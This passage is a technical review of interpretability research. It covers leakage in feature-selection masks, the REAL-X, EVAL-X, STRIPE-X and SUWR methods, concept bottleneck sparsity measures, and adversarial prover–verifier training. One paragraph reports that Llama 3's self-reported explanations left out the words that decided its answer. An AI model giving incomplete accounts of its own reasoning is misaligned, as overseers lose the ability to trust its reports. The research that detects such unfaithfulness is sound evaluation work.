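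The difference between 61% and 63% is too small to show that the shortest rationales were worse than random words, so it is safer to conclude that they gave people no measurable help. Shen and colleagues do report a significant difference at this length, but it is in how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not in how often they were right.

A short set of words may be sufficient for a classifier and still give a reader the wrong idea of a review. In one of the paper's examples, the rationale includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it.

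The study shows that a set can be short and sufficient for a model without being informative to a person, so the length of an explanation has to be tested with the people who will use it. It doesn't show that longer explanations give people a better understanding of the classifier, because participants had to guess the sentiment of a review, which gets easier as they read more of it. The model had also classified all the reviews correctly, so the study couldn't test whether rationales help people notice mistakes.

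## How the choice of inputs can itself give away the answer

A masked input gives the predictor the values of the selected features and also reveals which features the selector chose. That choice can itself carry information. In a small example from *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024), two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

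| x₁ | x₂ | What the mask shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The mask hides five of the eight entries (62.5%). A predictor that learns these four patterns is always right, even though one of two independent numbers isn't enough to work out their sum. If we knew only that x₁ is 1, the label could be 1 or 2 with equal probability. But this mask shows x₁ only when both features are 1, so seeing x₁ also tells us that x₂ is 1. Anyone who reads the mask as an explanation would wrongly conclude that x₂ doesn't matter in the first row.

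### A definition of leakage

*Leakage* is information about the label or the hidden inputs that the choice of entries carries. Puli and colleagues call it encoding and define it through conditional probabilities. Let S be the selected set and x_S the values of its features. A mask leaks if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

p(y | x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ p(y | x_S)

In the first row of the table, the label is 2 with probability 1 on the left side and 1/2 on the right. The two sides can differ only if the selected values leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose S, so a mask that is the same for every example never leaks.

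Oosterhuis and colleagues call this *label leakage*. They define *feature leakage* the same way, with the hidden features in place of the label. They proved that a selector is free of both exactly when the probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S. A selector therefore leaks if it chooses S with different probabilities for two examples that have the same values in S. In the table, (1, 1) and (1, 0) both have x₁ = 1, but the selector shows x₁ alone only for (1, 1).

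The two definitions sometimes give different results. Suppose a selector shows either the crest or the beak of a bird, depending on a hidden feature that is pure noise. There is feature leakage because the choice reveals something about the noise, but the mask passes the test of Puli and colleagues because the choice reveals nothing about the species.

### Three forms of leakage

In *position-based* leakage, the position of the selected feature encodes the answer, regardless of the feature's value. Puli and colleagues imagine a selector for patients who have either bacterial pneumonia or a cold. It infers the likely diagnosis from the full record, then selects the patient's height for pneumonia and hair color for a cold. Neither height nor hair color provides any information about pneumonia, but a predictor that has learned the code is as accurate as one given the whole record.

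In *prediction-based* leakage, the selector also predicts the answer first, but then selects the input that most strongly supports that answer by itself. One of their examples is the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector picks "terrible" because it is a stronger sign of a negative review than "not great", even though it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film. This form is harder to notice because the selected word fits the prediction.

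In the third form, a *switch feature* determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and show only the appropriate image. The image is relevant, but the mask leaves out the troponin value that determined the choice, and the choice of image reveals whether troponin was normal.

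### Why joint training rewards leakage

When the selector and predictor train together, they can develop a shared code that lowers both the prediction loss and the size penalty. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the features fully determine the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty that grows with mask size keeps at most one feature per example. The selector classifies the example and signals the class to the predictor through which feature it keeps.

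CUB has 200 species and 312 concepts, so a selector could assign each species its own concept and show only that one, whether or not that concept describes the bird. The selector can also signal probabilities when the label is uncertain, because there are many more masks than classes. There are 48,516 masks that show exactly two concepts, for example.

In their 2021 experiments, Jethani and colleagues had L2X select a single pixel from each handwritten digit in MNIST. Its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. One pixel's value gives little information about the digit, so nearly all of this accuracy must come from the pixel's position.

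Ellinson and colleagues use the example of a café to explain the incentive to hide a switch feature. The café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. A correct mask always shows the temperature. But if the selector hides it on warm days, the predictor can learn to treat the blank as "at least 20°C". The predictions stay the same and the penalty falls by λ on every warm day, so the correct mask doesn't minimize the training objective.

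This trick works for any feature that affects the label only through the range its value falls in. The selector can leave the feature out whenever its value is in the most common range. If the feature has two ranges, the mask can leave it out 50% of the time without losing accuracy when the examples are split evenly between them, and 80% of the time when the split is 80–20.

Ellinson and colleagues present this rate as a lower bound on the worst misidentification that leakage can produce. Training may fail to find the trick, or it may find one that hides the switch more often. In the synthetic tasks Syn4 to Syn6, the sign of X₁₁ determines which of two formulas applies. Because the formulas use different features, the rest of the mask reveals the sign, so the best solution never shows X₁₁.

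The table shows the share of examples in which the mask included X₁₁. Jethani and colleagues ran the 2021 tests, and Ellinson and colleagues ran the 2026 tests.

| Method | 2021, range over three tasks | 2026, typical result |
|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 38–47% | about 51% |
| L2X | 24–62% | about 58% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% |
| Hide&Seek | – | 100% |

INVASE's 51% is close to what the café trick would produce, but the match may be partly a coincidence. When Ellinson and colleagues varied the correlation between features, INVASE's average ranged from 6% to 84% in single runs. L2X's result is also weak evidence that it learned to encode the answer in its choice of features. In 2026, L2X had to select five features, which left room for the switch, X₁₁, in every mask, so leaving it out did not make the masks any smaller.

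### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X prevents a shared code by training its predictor separately, on the random masks described earlier, which keep each feature with probability 0.5. Because these masks are unrelated to the label, the predictor can learn only from the visible values. The selector then trains against this predictor. Showing a patient's height no longer helps, because the predictor has not learned to associate height with pneumonia.

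REAL-X also uses better gradients than INVASE, and these could have explained REAL-X's results. To test this, Jethani and colleagues built a comparison method, BASE-X, that uses the same gradients and penalty as REAL-X but trains jointly. BASE-X included the switch feature in only 24% to 35% of examples, so the separate training explains REAL-X's results.

The predictor gets little training on masks that keep very few features. With 11 features, about 11% of random masks keep three or fewer, and with 100 features practically none do. Ellinson and colleagues think this is why REAL-X's predictions get worse as its masks keep fewer features.

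Puli and colleagues found in 2024 that REAL-X can still hide a switch, an input that determines which other input predicts the label, although Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. Their simulation used five independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first three are a, b and the switch c, and the other two are noise. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and b with probability 0.9 if c is 0.

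Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X to select only one feature of each simulated input. On at least 80% of these inputs, it made the same selection as a mask that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. They found REAL-X's selections by comparing all the options for each input, without training a selector, so the result follows from REAL-X's objective and not from poor training.

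If the predictor's only input is a = 1, it assigns label 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The table compares four masks by the average log-probability that the predictor assigns to the true label, where higher is better.

| What the mask shows | Probability of the likelier label | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| a, always | 0.7 | −0.61 |
| a or b, whichever c makes relevant | 0.7 | −0.44 |
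| c, and whichever of a and b is relevant | 0.9 | −0.33 |

When only one input can be selected, the third mask is the best available, so REAL-X hides the switch, but when two can be selected, it is better to include the switch. This reconciles most of the conflicting results, because the masks in Syn4 to Syn6 could include X₁₁ alongside other inputs.

A size penalty λ can have the same effect as a strict limit. Adding the switch, c, to the third mask improves the score by about 0.12, while adding the first input to an empty mask improves it by 0.25. If λ lies between these two numbers, REAL-X's objective again favors showing one input and hiding the switch. REAL-X's perfect record on the benchmark therefore depends on a small enough penalty.

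### What the predictor uses and what the mask conveys

In the third row of that table, the predictor doesn't use the leak. When the mask shows that a is 1, the predictor assigns label 1 a probability of 0.7, although with this selector the label is 1 in 90% of such cases. A person who knows how the selector works can infer from seeing a that c must be 1, and so arrive at the more accurate probability of 0.9.

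Separate training therefore stops the predictor from decoding the mask, but the mask still carries the information and leaks under both definitions above. A reader who doesn't know the selector's rule sees only a and may conclude that c is irrelevant, even though changing c could change the label.

The predictor can also benefit from leakage without decoding anything, because a selector that has access to every input can choose values that lead the predictor to the right answer. In the earlier example, where the label is the sum of two features, a predictor that uses only the visible values predicts 1 when neither feature is visible, 1.5 when only a 1 is visible, and 0.5 when only a 0 is visible.

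Suppose the selector shows neither feature when they differ and one when they are equal. The predictor is then exactly right half the time and off by 0.5 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.125. The mask shows half a feature on average. Without leakage, the lowest possible error for a mask of that average size is 0.375.

Oosterhuis and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to test existing methods. Their label was (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀)², where all ten features are 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible inputs, so they could use linear programming to calculate the lowest error that masks without leakage can reach at each average size. A method with a lower error at the same average size must leak.

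L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had lower errors at some sizes. TabNet, which builds the selection into a single network, predicted every label correctly from two features, although the label depends on ten. Yet in the same paper, both TabNet and REAL-X found the switch feature in Syn4 and Syn5 at least 98.9% of the time. A method can therefore pass the switch test and still leak the answer in other ways.

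### Random replacement

Hide&Seek keeps joint training but replaces hidden values with values from other examples. If the mask hides the temperature on a warm day, the café's predictor receives the temperature of some random day. The predictor can no longer use a blank as a signal for "warm", so hiding the temperature makes its predictions worse.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the replacement values come from the distribution of the hidden features given the selected ones. The predictor's inputs would then follow the same distribution as real examples, so replaced values couldn't be distinguished from real ones. In practice, Hide&Seek draws each value independently, so a predictor could in principle detect replacements from improbable combinations, such as a huge credit card bill one month and a tiny one the next. But even when every pair of features had a correlation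 of 0.9, Hide&Seek included the switch in more than 99% of examples.

The argument also assumes that the selected set is fixed in advance. If the selector chooses the set after looking at the hidden values, even ideal draws can change the distribution. For example, filling the blanks left by the mask from the first table with random 0s and 1s makes the pair (1, 1) appear in 31% of the predictor's inputs instead of 25%. Ellinson and colleagues mention this problem for knockoffs, another kind of replacement value, but it also affects conditional draws.

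Random replacement therefore makes a code noisy and harder to use, but doesn't rule it out. Ellinson and colleagues also test only for leakage through switch features, so their results don't show how often prediction-based leakage occurs in Hide&Seek's masks.

### Revealing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent leakage by restricting what the selector can see. In their method, *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR), all features start hidden. In each round, the selector receives only the values revealed so far and decides whether to stop. If it continues, it chooses one or more features to reveal, and it can't hide them again. Once the selector stops, the predictor classifies the example from the revealed values.

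A feature that stays hidden can't have influenced any of these decisions. The probability of the final mask therefore depends only on the values it shows, which is the condition for no leakage. This holds however the selector and predictor were trained, even if they were trained together.

The first choice cannot depend on the input. When classifying birds, the selector would have to start with the same concept for every photograph, or pick one at random, and could adapt only from the second concept on. For example, it might always select bill shape first, then the crest for one bird and the wings for another.

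Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that REAL-X's trouble with a single input is unavoidable when a mask must keep exactly one feature and every combination of values can occur. Without leakage, the probability of showing only feature i can depend only on xᵢ. If xᵢ changes and the other features don't, the probabilities of the other choices stay the same. All the probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of choosing i can't change either. The selector can therefore avoid leakage only by ignoring the example entirely.

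Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can produce every leak-free mask if all combinations of feature values are possible. They show that it can't produce all of them if some combinations are impossible. Suppose exactly one of three features is 1 in each example, and a mask shows only that feature. The mask doesn't leak, since a visible 1 already implies that the other two are 0. SUWR can't reproduce this mask, because it might reveal a 0 first and would then have to keep it.

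In 2024 tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues, SUWR always included the switch feature in Syn4 to Syn6 and found at least 97% of the relevant features. On Syn4, 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant, but it predicted better than the older methods, with an AUROC of 0.810 against at most 0.792. The researchers suspect that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit.

On small images of clothing, SUWR revealed patches of nine pixels at a time. It recognized one pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, one of which was empty. We can be sure the predictor used nothing else, but such a mask may still look odd to a person. Each round also requires another run of the selector, which is slow if an image needs many rounds.

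### Detecting leakage with EVAL-X

Most methods lack SUWR's guarantee, so their masks need a separate test. Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X for this purpose. It trains a new model on random masks, as REAL-X does with its predictor, and then gives this model the features the selector chose. If the original predictor relied on a code, the new model can't decode it, so its predictions get worse.

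The table shows the 2021 results on MNIST. Each method used the smallest masks that kept its own accuracy within five percentage points of the accuracy of a network given the full image.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing among ten digits. The comparison gives REAL-X an advantage because its selector was trained against a predictor of the same kind as the evaluator. But two radiologists also preferred REAL-X's masks when they ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

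EVAL-X detects position-based leakage well, since the selected values carry little or no information about the label. It is less reliable for the other two forms. Puli and colleagues proved that only a mask without leakage can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score, measured as the average log-probability of the true label. But when a size limit makes that score unattainable, a leaking mask can score highest. In the example with a, b and c, EVAL-X gives −0.44 to the mask that hides the switch and −0.61 to the mask that always shows a.

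Accuracy is an even weaker test. The evaluator predicts the right label 90% of the time whether the mask hides the switch or includes it. Hiding the switch lowers the evaluator's probability from 0.9 to 0.7, but both are above 0.5 and give the same label. In their simulations, Puli and colleagues found the same problem with AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks the examples.

### Adding a penalty for leakage

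STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a measure of leakage from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I

I is the average mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose S, given the values in S. It is zero exactly when the mask doesn't leak. In the a, b and c example, I is about 0.10 for the mask that hides the switch. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use, that mask's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5.

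I is estimated by training a classifier to predict whether the selector chose S, both from the values in S alone and from those values together with the label. If adding the label changes the prediction, the choice of S contains information about the label that the values don't.

With a large enough α, every leaking mask provably scores lower than every mask without leakage. The score for guessing from the class frequencies alone is a natural threshold. For two equally common classes, it is log 0.5, or −0.69. Apart from estimation errors, a mask without leakage never scores below this threshold.

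Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of four quarters. The left quarters are colored, and each right quarter contains a photograph of a cat or a dog. The color is a switch feature because it determines which photograph gives the label, the top right one if the color is blue and the bottom right one if it is red.

| What the mask shows | Leaks? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the relevant animal | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
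| Always the bottom animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The upper or lower color, as a code for the label | position-based | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The quarter that best supports the predicted label | prediction-based | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant animal without the color | switch feature | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X ranks the position-based mask last, but it ranks the other two leaking masks above the one that always shows the bottom animal. STRIPE-X scores all three leaking masks below the threshold of −0.69. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one quarter of each image, it chose the relevant animal without the color every time, and STRIPE-X flagged the leak.

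They also tested explanations written by a language model. In 2024, they gave Llama 3 reviews that contained one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for a film. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The prompt asked for the sentiment about the film and all the words the model had looked at. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the second sentence, which determines which adjective applies. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The result may not carry over to the much stronger models that have since replaced Llama 3.

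Both tests depend on how well their models are trained. If the EVAL-X model wrongly associates an irrelevant feature with a class, a mask that shows this feature can get an excellent score. In STRIPE-X, a large α magnifies small errors in the estimate of I, while a small α can let leaks through.

STRIPE-X also needs enough examples of each selected set to learn when the selector chooses it. The image masks in the table involve at most four different sets, and for Llama 3 the test covered only the five most common selections. A mask over 312 concepts could differ for almost every photograph, which would leave the classifier very few examples of each set to learn from.

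## Selecting concepts for a class, a task or a single example

Many concept bottleneck models have a fixed list of concepts for each class, while others use a gate to pick concepts for each photograph. A list of five concepts therefore applies to a whole class in the first kind of model, but only to a single photograph in the second.

### Sparse weights for each class

The final layer of a concept bottleneck model has one weight for every pair of concept and class, or 55,600 weights for 278 concepts and 200 bird species. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, set most of them to zero with an elastic net penalty that is almost entirely L1. They tried different penalty strengths until the lists of concepts for the classes had the length they wanted. The concept scores were already fixed and standardized, so training couldn't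 reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and enlarging the scores to compensate.

To get their concepts, the researchers split an ordinary image classifier's internal activity into separate patterns. GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model that also accepts images, named each pattern after comparing photographs that activate it with others that don't. GPT-4.1 then marked each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 photographs, and the researchers trained a new layer to predict these marks. The marks are imperfect. When GPT-4.1 marked CUB's own attributes in the same way, it agreed with the human annotators 69% of the time, although their annotations are also noisy.

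Like the lists of 25 to 35 concepts in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), these lists are the same for every photograph of a class. The list for cardinals can include "red crest" even when a branch hides the crest. The photograph affects only how much each concept contributes, which is the concept's weight multiplied by its score for that photograph.

### Counting weights and counting contributions

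The *number of effective concepts* (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class. It is easy to compute, but a low NEC limits how many concepts the whole model can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model has 15 non-zero weights and can use at most 15 concepts. That may be too few if a class varies a lot. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet puts in one class whether they are peeled or growing in a field.

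They therefore propose the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC). For each photograph and class, they rank the concepts by the absolute size of their contributions and count how many of the largest are needed to reach a share τ of the total, usually 95%. The NCC is the average of this count over all photographs and classes.

For one photograph of a great grey shrike, the contributions to the correct species were 4.64 for a black mask across the eyes, 1.75 for a gray body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for a light gray body with black wings. The other 273 concepts added up to 0.0, and if none of them contributed anything, the total is 8.52. The top three concepts cover 94% of that total and the top four cover 97%, so the count for this decision is four concepts.

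If τ is 100%, every non-zero contribution counts, and the NCC equals the NEC unless some score is exactly zero. The table compares models with an NEC of 5 and models with an NCC of 5 at τ = 95%. ISIC2018 contains photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion.

| Dataset | Concepts available | In use at NEC 5 | Accuracy | In use at NCC 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 278 | 253 | 72.5% | 271 | 73.7% |
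| ISIC2018 | 73 | 29 | 69.4% | 47 | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 2,343 | 71.2% | 2,572 | 72.2% |

The difference is largest for skin lesions, where seven classes with five weights each allow at most 35 concepts. On CUB, both models use nearly all the available concepts. Five weights for each of 200 species give 1,000 in total, so each of the 253 concepts is used for about four species on average. Anyone verifying that the concept names are accurate would have to check 253 or 271 of them rather than five, and another model with the same accuracy might use different concepts.

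The NCC also leaves out the remaining 5% of the contributions, which can still decide between two species with nearly equal sums. It is an average over all 200 species, including the 199 that the classifier rejects. A concept can also contribute by being absent. For the same shrike, another model's explanation included "NOT red shoulders" and "NOT large black spider".

A low NCC also does not prove that a model's predictions depend on the named concepts. De Santis's group replaced all the concept names in several models with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza". One of the models was VLG-CBM, a 2024 method that assigns each concept to certain classes and uses an object detector to search for it only in photographs of those classes. With the meaningless phrases and an NCC of about 1.5, VLG-CBM was nearly as accurate as an unrestricted network. If a phrase can be marked as present only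 in photographs of one species, predicting the phrase is almost the same as predicting the species.

When the detector searched all photographs for every phrase, accuracy fell sharply. With the researchers' own method, real concepts did better than meaningless phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from about 10 upward. Papers on concept models call this leakage as well, although here the extra information is in the scores rather than the choice of concepts.

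The gap between methods also depends on the number of concepts. At an NCC of 5, the Label-Free method identified 58.1% of the birds in CUB, compared with 73.7% for the method of De Santis's group. Averaged over six NCC levels from 5 to 30, the figures were 71.1% and 74.2%. Comparing the methods with long lists of concepts would therefore obscure most of the difference.

### A gate for each photograph

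Panousis and Marcos place the mask between the concept scores and the species:

ŷ = (z · W)ᵀ a

Here a is the vector of concept scores, W contains a weight for each concept and species, and the mask z has one entry per concept. The sum for species c is z₁w₁c·a₁ + z₂w₂c·a₂ + …, so a concept with z = 0 drops out of all 200 sums.

This makes the lists easier to compare across species. If a mask keeps 11 concepts, all 200 sums use the same 11 scores. In a model with five weights per class, comparing two species can involve ten concepts, and comparing all 200 can involve 253. But the masked model's weights are not sparse, so each of the 11 concepts can count for or against every species.

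For each concept, the selector computes one number φ from CLIP's numerical summary of the photograph. Panousis and Marcos compared three ways to turn φ into a mask entry:

- *L1*: the entry is sigmoid(φ), and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the entries.
- *L0*: φ controls a Hard Concrete gate, and the penalty is proportional to the expected number of open gates.
- *Bernoulli*: the mask keeps the concept with probability π = sigmoid(φ), and the penalty measures how far π is from a fixed prior probability of 0.0001.

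The Bernoulli penalty for one concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

π log(π/0.0001) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/0.9999)

The penalty is 9.2 for a concept that is always kept and 3.9 for one that is kept half the time. In general, it is about 9.2π minus the entropy of the choice, where π is the probability of keeping the concept and the entropy is at most 0.69. It is therefore close to a penalty on the expected number of concepts kept, but slightly lower for gates that are neither always open nor always closed.

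Panousis and Marcos first train the selector and the weights W together for 1,500 passes through the data. They then freeze the selector, set every mask entry to 0 or 1 with a cut-off, and retrain W for 200 passes. They repeat the thresholding and retraining for many cut-offs. Retraining lets the weights adapt to the hard mask, which can repair some of the damage done by applying a cut-off to a soft mask.

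Gates also work on text, where the right number of concepts depends heavily on the task. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module turns the internal representation of a word into a vector of concept values v and multiplies it by a gate:

g = sigmoid((Wv + b)/τ)

Here τ is a temperature, and W and b are learned. The classifier receives only the gated values, pooled over the words of the text. After training, other language models name each concept based on the phrases that activate it most.

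The training loss includes up to six penalties, for example on the size of the concept values and on the overlap between concepts. Ranjbar and colleagues weight these penalties separately for each task and turn some off. When the model recognized toxic comments, about 22 concepts per comment had values above 0.1, and the ten strongest made up 96% of the total. When it filled in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary, 546 of 768 concepts were above 0.1 and the ten strongest made up only 17%, so a limit on the number of concepts that suits the first task would remove most of those used in the second.

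Removing the concepts that most supported a correct "toxic" prediction lowered its probability by 0.35 on average, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it by 0.003. On news articles, the ten strongest concepts made up 50% of the total in the model trained with the penalties and 10% in a similar model trained without them. The model with the penalties was slightly less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on news topics and toxicity. The loss was larger on a task with 28 emotions, where the macro-F1 score fell from 0.52 to 0.46.

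### Do the kept concepts describe the photograph?

A gate can keep a short list and predict the right species while the listed concepts are not in the photograph. Panousis and Marcos designed a score called *Clarity* to penalize this. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *Sparsity* (S) is the average share of concepts that the mask hides.
- *Precision* (P) is the average share of the kept concepts that annotators marked as present in that photograph. An empty mask counts as zero.
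- *Accuracy* (A) is the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it is sensitive to its smallest component. For S = 0.837, P = 0.153 and A = 0.832, Clarity is about 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.61.

Panousis and Marcos combined the three kinds of mask with concept scores from two sources, CLIP and an attribute predictor, which is a single layer trained on the annotations of individual photographs. On CUB, the attribute predictor detects the concepts much better, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for CLIP. The table shows the CUB results with the larger of two image encoders. For each model, the researchers chose the cut-off with the highest Clarity on validation data.

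| Concept scores | Mask | Accuracy | Concepts kept (of 312) | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Attribute predictor | L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Attribute predictor | L0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Attribute predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

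The L0 mask over CLIP scores has the highest accuracy and the lowest Clarity. Its precision of 15.3% is only a little better than chance, since a mask that keeps nearly all 312 concepts has a precision of about 10.6%. Annotators marked 34 concepts for one photograph of a cactus wren. The L0 mask over CLIP scores kept 27, including two of the 34. The Bernoulli mask over the attribute predictor kept 12, including six of the 34.

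The pattern was similar on SUN, which has photographs of places and 102 concepts. The L0 mask over CLIP scores was 65.1% accurate and kept about 45 concepts with 10.4% precision. The Bernoulli mask over the attribute predictor was 56.4% accurate and kept about 13 concepts with 34.5% precision.

Earlier papers often measured how many of the 312 yes-or-no entries agree with the annotations. Panousis and Marcos show why this is misleading. Only about a tenth of the concepts are present in a typical photograph, so even an empty mask would agree with about 90% of the annotations. With L1 masks, agreement was 88.2% for CLIP scores and 89.6% for the attribute predictor, but precision was 17.5% and 47.4%.

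The choice between class-level and photograph-level selection affected precision less than the source of the scores did. Panousis and Marcos also tested the Label-Free method with CUB's 312 concepts, counting a concept as kept if its contribution to the predicted species was above a cut-off. The method kept about 12 concepts with a precision of 16.9% and identified 70.1% of the birds. The Bernoulli mask over CLIP scores identified more birds correctly, but its precision was almost the same, at 18.2%. Replacing the CLIP scores with those from the trained attribute predictor tripled the mask's precision. The test isn't entirely fair to the Label-Free method, which was designed for large sets of automatically generated concepts.

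Even when the attribute predictor's scores are good, a learned mask has lower precision than a simple threshold but gives higher classification accuracy. Keeping every concept that the predictor scores above 0.7 leaves about ten, of which 77% are correct, but a classifier trained on them identifies only 46.9% of the birds. With the Bernoulli mask, which keeps about as many concepts, accuracy rises to 77.5%, although only 54% of the concepts are correct.

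Some of the wrong concepts may be typical of the species but hidden in that photograph. The selector may also encode the species in its choice of concepts, since it trains together with the classifier. Precision can't distinguish these two causes, but a test like EVAL-X could help.

Clarity needs annotations for every photograph, and CUB's are noisy, so some concepts that count as wrong may be visible. It doesn't penalize a mask for leaving out important concepts. Its sparsity component also depends on the number of available concepts. Keeping 50 concepts gives a sparsity of 0.84 if there are 312 and 0.995 if there are 10,000, although a reader has to go through 50 either way.

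### Clarity and trust

Panousis and Marcos tested whether people trust a model more if its Clarity is high. They recruited 50 people online, without requiring any knowledge of birds, and used 100 photographs and eight models. Each participant saw 30 examples with the concepts that one model had kept and judged from these whether the model had predicted the right species. Answers ranged from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"), and a model's trust score is the average of the answers about it.

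The average trust score was 0.79 for models with an attribute predictor and −0.03, or roughly neutral, for models with CLIP scores. The table shows how closely each measure followed the trust scores.

| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.975 | 0.0001 |
| Geometric mean of the three components | 0.967 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.940 | 0.0005 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three components | 0.912 | 0.0016 |
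| Sparsity | 0.632 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.468 | 0.24 |

These correlations rest on only eight points, one for each model, and the models fall into two groups, with high trust and high Clarity for the attribute predictor and low values of both for CLIP. Any measure that separates the two groups will have a high correlation. The study is good evidence that people find lists with correct concepts more convincing, but it can't show that Clarity is better than precision alone. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the same correlation of 0.975.

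Trust here means that participants believed the prediction, whether or not it was right, so a model that lists convincing concepts next to a wrong species would also get a high trust score. Testing whether the lists help people recognize mistakes would require comparing each participant's judgments with the true species.

### A helpful and an adversarial selector

In all the models described so far, the classifier trains only on masks meant to help it. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) adds a second selector that learns to choose misleading concepts from the same photograph. The method builds on *Merlin–Arthur classifiers*, which Wäldchen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for masks over pixels. Merlin is the helpful selector (the prover), Morgana is the adversarial selector, and Arthur is the classifier (the verifier).

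For ordinary photographs, the concepts are the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, and CLIP provides the scores. Each prover selects exactly 32 concepts. The verifier is a small neural network that receives only the scores of the selected concepts. Besides the classes, it has an output for rejecting the input.

Let p be the verifier's probabilities when it receives the helpful prover's concepts and q its probabilities when it receives the adversarial prover's. If y is the correct class, the losses are

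L_helpful = −log p_y

L_adversarial = −log(q_y + q_reject)

L_verifier = (1 − γ) · L_helpful + γ · L_adversarial

Turan and colleagues write the adversarial loss in a longer form that simplifies to this one. The loss is low when the verifier names the correct class or rejects the input. For example, if the verifier sees the adversarial prover's concepts and assigns probabilities of 0.2 to the correct class, 0.7 to rejection and 0.1 to wrong classes, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11.

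Each training step updates the helpful prover to lower L_helpful and the adversarial prover to raise L_adversarial, then updates the verifier to lower its combined loss. The provers train with soft masks, while the verifier trains with hard masks that keep the 32 largest entries. After training, only the helpful prover and the verifier are used.

*Completeness* is the share of examples that the verifier classifies correctly from the helpful prover's concepts, which is the system's ordinary accuracy. *Soundness* is the share of examples that the verifier either classifies correctly or rejects when given the adversarial prover's concepts. Both measures are needed, since a verifier that rejects every input has 100% soundness but 0% completeness.

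The adversarial prover makes it harder for the other two networks to develop a code. In the earlier example, a selector showed a patient's height for pneumonia and hair color for a cold. An adversarial prover could show the height of a patient with a cold, and a verifier that had learned the code would predict pneumonia. Training would then push the verifier to stop relying on the code.

The same applies to switch features. In the earlier example, the switch c determined whether a or b predicted the label. Suppose the relevant feature now always equals the label, instead of 90% of the time. If the provers can show only one feature, the helpful prover can show whichever of a and b is relevant, and the verifier can predict its value. Completeness is then 100%. But the adversarial prover can show the irrelevant one, which differs from the label half the time, so soundness is 50%. If the provers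 can show two features, the helpful prover can include the switch. The verifier can then reject any pair other than the switch and the matching feature, so completeness and soundness both reach 100%.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, and on ImageNet. For the two methods with provers, accuracy means completeness.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
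| ResNet-50 on whole images | 81.5% | 76.0% |
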